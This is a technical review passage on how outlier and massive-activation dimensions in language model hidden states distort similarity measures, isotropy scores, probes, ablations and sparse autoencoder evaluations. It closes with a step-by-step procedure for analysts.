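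Euclidean distance has a related problem. A constant coordinate cancels out of the difference between two vectors, but a coordinate with high variance does not. In GPT-2's layer 9, removing the three coordinates with the highest variance leaves 0.2% of the variation in distances explained. In BERT's last layer, removing one leaves 99%. (For RoBERTa and XLNet, the published distance results match the cosine results digit for digit, so they can't be relied on.)

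Timkey and van Schijndel then tested whether correcting for these coordinates makes the cosine more meaningful. They used four datasets in which people had rated the similarity or relatedness of word pairs, 4,577 pairs in all. Each word's vector was an average over 200 to 500 sentences. They ranked the pairs by cosine and compared this ranking with the human one.

Standardization worked best, improving agreement with human judgments in every layer of every model except the early layers of BERT. Subtracting the mean alone failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the largest coordinates also vary widely. Removing the seven leading principal components (the directions along which the vectors vary most) failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Replacing each vector's entries with their ranks helped everywhere, though often less than standardizing.

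Earlier studies had found that the last layers of such models represent word meaning poorly, but after standardization, cosine similarities from the last layers matched human ratings about as well as those from the middle layers. The last layers already contained the information, but in coordinates that contributed almost nothing to the raw cosine.

### What rescaling leaves out

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity dominate the model's behaviour. They zeroed one coordinate at a time in one of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate cosine similarity changed the predictions very little. The mismatch between a coordinate's effect on similarity and its effect on predictions was milder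 in BERT.

Timkey and van Schijndel establish that a coordinate's share of the cosine is a poor estimate of its influence on the output, but they do not show that these models can do without their outliers. They note that zeroing a dominant coordinate often changes predictions more than zeroing an ordinary one. Kovaleva and colleagues found that disabling BERT's outlier dimensions in the last layer alone did far less damage than disabling them in every layer.

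Rescaling or dropping outlier dimensions is sound for studying how the ordinary coordinates are arranged, for example whether words with related meanings lie close together. It is misleading for studying what the model computes, because later layers receive the original vector. In Pythia-12B, Macocco and colleagues found that the rank correlation between how often the model predicts a word and how common that word is fell from 0.70 to 0.53 when they set the last layer's outlier dimensions to zero. An analyst who dropped those dimensions would be studying a model with a much weaker preference for common words.

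To study what a block receives, one can apply that block's normalization and learned scales before measuring similarity. If the learned scale at the outlier coordinate is small, as Qiu and colleagues found in their models, the outlier will no longer dominate the result. The result will still include the outlier's effect on the size of the other coordinates, which standardizing the raw hidden state would hide.

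### Isotropy and performance

People who argue for removing outliers often assume that good representations are isotropic, meaning they vary equally in all directions. Timkey and van Schijndel use a high average cosine as the sign that a space is not isotropic. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) object in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that the average cosine depends mainly on where the vectors are centred. In the coin-flip example, a constant entry of 300 raises the cosine to 0.99, although the vectors still vary equally in the other 767 directions.

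Their measure, IsoScore*, uses the covariance matrix instead. It takes the eigenvalues, rescales them into a vector $\hat\Lambda$ of length $\sqrt d$, and computes how far they are from being equal:

$$\delta = \frac{\|\hat\Lambda - \mathbf 1\|}{\sqrt{2(d-\sqrt d)}}.$$

The defect $\delta$ is 0 when all eigenvalues are equal and 1 when only one is nonzero. A further formula turns it into a score that runs from 1 (fully isotropic) to 0. Rudman and Eickhoff added this score to the loss when they fine-tuned BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT on nine language tasks:

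$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,(1-\text{IsoScore}^\star).$$

A positive $\lambda$ makes the hidden states more isotropic and a negative one makes them less so. Scores tended to fall as isotropy rose, most clearly on question answering (SQuAD), RTE and STS-B. This trend is a stronger result than the gains over ordinary fine-tuning. With a negative $\lambda$, the models beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 comparisons, tied in one and did worse in five. The gains are small, about 0.35 points on average, and the researchers could tune $\lambda$ for each task, a setting the ordinary models lacked.

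They also tested an older penalty that pushes the average cosine towards zero. It shifted the mean of the activations, mostly in one dimension. After fine-tuning, the IsoScore* of the last layer was still only between 0.004 and 0.007, which means almost all the variance lay in a few directions. Studies that lowered the average cosine and saw a benefit may therefore have measured the effect of recentring.

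Rudman and Eickhoff caution that fine-tuning forces a model to change its representations quickly, so their result may not hold for a model trained to be isotropic from the start. Their result also concerns changes to the model itself, so it is not an argument against standardizing a copy of the hidden states for measurement, which leaves the model unchanged. It does count against treating isotropy as a sign of quality.

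### Capping the dimensions with the highest variance

Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, provide a recent example of a check for outliers. They compare eight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters by the geometry of their last-layer hidden states. One of their measures is the participation ratio. With $\lambda_i$ for the $K$ eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, it is

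$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{1}{K}\,\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2},$$

which is 1 if the variance is spread evenly and $1/K$ if it all lies in one direction. A similar measure, the effective rank, uses the entropy of the eigenvalues.

To test whether outliers determined the results, they capped the five dimensions with the highest variance at three standard deviations from the mean. The largest dimension held about 9% of the variance on average (1% to 17%, depending on the model), and the top five together about 19%. On both measures, the eight models ranked in the same order with and without the cap. The correlations between these measures and the models' scores on a pattern-completion task did not change either, so the conclusions about the last layer still hold.

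However, capping values at three standard deviations is a mild test for outlier dimensions. If a coordinate has roughly normal values with a standard deviation of 30, the cap at 90 changes about 0.3% of the values and leaves the coordinate's variance almost unchanged. The cap reduces massive activations much more. If a coordinate is near zero except for a spike at one token in a thousand, the cap reduces the spike to about a tenth of its size and the coordinate's variance to about a hundredth. For these models, the finding that no dimension accounts for more than 17% of the variance is more reassuring than the unchanged ranking.

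In the middle layers of all eight models, both measures fall to their lower limit, which means that nearly all the variance lies in one direction. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that these layers condense the input into abstract, compact signals. But the bound by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues shows that a massive activation at the first token would produce the same fall. The reported check with capped dimensions does not cover the middle layers, so it does not rule out this explanation.

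### Probes and the removal of one direction

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as a verb's tense, from the hidden state. Probes can succeed even where one direction holds almost all the variance. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, tested 25 models and found that in GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, very few principal components account for 95% of the variance in the middle layers. The largest activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B was about 8,000. Linear probes for English word endings still had about 90% accuracy or higher throughout the models.

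In Llama-3-8B, Li and Subramani found no activation above about 40. They collected hidden states only at words, so they probably missed the start-of-sequence token, where this model has its massive activations. They also report that adding a vector to change a word's ending was less effective in layers with a strongly dominant direction. They did not repeat the test without the outliers, so the dominant direction may not be the cause.

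Outliers can still affect probe training. Many probes, including theirs, are trained with a penalty on large weights. A coordinate with a standard deviation of 1,000 needs a weight of only 0.001 to change the prediction by 1, so the penalty favours it over an equally informative coordinate of ordinary size. Standardizing the inputs first removes this advantage.

Standardizing creates a problem if the analyst then deletes the probe's direction from the model (Jiang, 2026, *Refit the Probe*). Converting the probe back to the original coordinates means dividing each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation. Suppose the probe gives equal weight to an outlier coordinate with a standard deviation of 60 and an ordinary one with a standard deviation of 1. In the original space, the outlier's weight is a sixtieth of the other's, so deleting the direction hardly affects the outlier. A small drop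 in performance would then be weak evidence about the outlier's importance.

Jiang's main argument applies to any ablation of a single direction, including a coordinate. Suppose a model stores a yes-or-no variable $y$ twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and a probe uses the first entry. Deleting that entry leaves $(0, y)$. A newly trained probe can still recover $y$ perfectly from the second entry, so the deletion removes no information. The model fails if later layers use the first entry and is unaffected if they use the second, but neither result tests whether the model needs $y$.

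Jiang trained small transformers and other sequence models to track the parity of a string of bits, the nesting depth of brackets, or the product of a series of permutations. He trained a probe to recover the tracked quantity, deleted the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was nearly always as accurate as the first. On the bracket task, the transformer lost close to a third of its accuracy after the deletion, even though the new probe still recovered the depth perfectly.

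He then repeated the cycle, deleting one direction after another until no linear probe beat chance or he reached a limit on the number of directions. On the parity and permutation tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78–98% of the accuracy above chance in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while deleting random sets of the same size removed at most 4%. Many of the erasures reached the limit with some information left.

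None of these experiments targeted outliers, but the argument helps separate a model's need for a suitable value at an outlier coordinate from its need for information, which zero ablation tends to conflate. If zeroing coordinate 381 damages BERT, the trained model needs a suitable value there. The damage would not show that the model needs the word-frequency information that correlates with the coordinate, since other coordinates may hold the same information. A harmless ablation would not show that the model can do without that information either. Retraining a probe for word frequency after the ablation would show whether the information was gone. If the coordinate works as a constant, it holds no such information, and replacing it with its mean is a more useful test.

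### Sparse autoencoders and activation patching

A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction, or feature, corresponds to something meaningful. They commonly judge the autoencoder by the share of variance it explains and rank its features by how much damage removing each one does. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, show that outliers distort both measures.

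Massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variance along the first principal component. In that case, an autoencoder that reproduces this component exactly but misses a third of the remaining variance still explains more than 99.9% of the total. If $w_1$ is the first component's share of the variance, the fraction of the remaining variance that the autoencoder misses is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the fraction of the total variance that it misses. The autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained on Qwen2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the first component.

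The ranking of features was no more reliable. In five of ten models, the most important features were less reproducible than features chosen at random. When the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random start, on average 43 to 48 of the 50 most important features had no counterpart, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 random features.

Delisle and Tan attribute this to the many ways several features can combine to form one dominant direction. Suppose two features contribute $(50, 3)$ and $(50, -3)$ to a hidden state, with the dominant direction first. Together they give $(100, 0)$. Removing the second leaves $(50, 3)$, which halves the large component and also introduces an error of 3 in an ordinary direction. When they removed only each important feature's component in the ordinary directions, in four models, they reproduced 88–100% of the damage. The features ranked high because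 removing them upset a cancellation, so the damage was little evidence of any meaning they might have.

Their remedy is to subtract the first component, train the autoencoder on the rest, and add the component back to the autoencoder's output. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 features that recur between training runs rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction of the remaining variance improved by 34% in Qwen2.5-7B but by less than 5% in the other models tested.

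A simpler approach is to leave out the tokens with massive activations. Google's *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2, excludes activations from tokens that mark the start or end of a text. This works only if the large values are confined to the excluded tokens. Delisle and Tan report that leaving out the first position lowers the first component's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen2.5-7B.

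These tokens can be important to the model even if they are left out of training. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that first-token states, whose norms are often more than ten times those of other states, have unusually low relative reconstruction error. Yet replacing them with their reconstructions harmed the model's predictions more than replacing states at other positions. A 1% error in a vector that large can be greater in absolute size than a 10% error in an ordinary one, and other tokens attend to the first token.

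Activation patching copies part of a hidden state from one run of a model into another to see what changes. None of these papers tests how outliers affect it, but two risks follow from how normalization works. Copying a first-token state to a later position would carry over a massive activation, so normalization would shrink everything else at that position. Reading values on one side of a normalization and writing them on the other would give the outliers the wrong size. Jiang points out that this is easy to do by accident, because for Pythia models the standard software returns hidden states from before each block, except for the last state, which has already passed through the final normalization.

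### A procedure for analysts

1. Locate the outliers in the model and layer under study, because their positions differ between training runs. Compute each large coordinate's mean and standard deviation separately for the start token, for punctuation and for ordinary tokens. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) shows why this matters in GPT2-Medium, where some channels are large at every position and the most extreme values occur only at the first. According to the paper, heavy attention to the first token could plausibly explain those extreme values, but not the channels that are large everywhere.

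2. Match the correction to the kind of outlier. For massive activations, leave out the affected tokens and check that the variance is no longer concentrated in one direction. For a coordinate that is large but nearly constant, subtract the mean. For one that also varies widely, standardize. If the model has been rotated for quantization, look for a dominant principal component instead, since no single coordinate will stand out.

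3. Report the result with and without the correction. If the two agree, the outliers do not matter for that question. If they differ, say which coordinates or tokens cause the difference. For autoencoders, give the variance explained outside the first component as well as the total.

4. To test whether the model needs an outlier, edit the original hidden states and replace the value with its mean before trying zero. Use one mean for the start token and another for later tokens. Repeat the edit in later layers if they could restore the value.

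5. Compare the damage with that from editing an equal number of random coordinates, and also with a random change of equal length. The first control is too mild, because ordinary values are small. The second is probably too harsh, because a change of length 2,500 spread over 4,096 coordinates adds about 39 to each, far more than their usual size. If the claim is that the model needs some information the outlier carries, train a new probe on the edited states to check that the information is gone.
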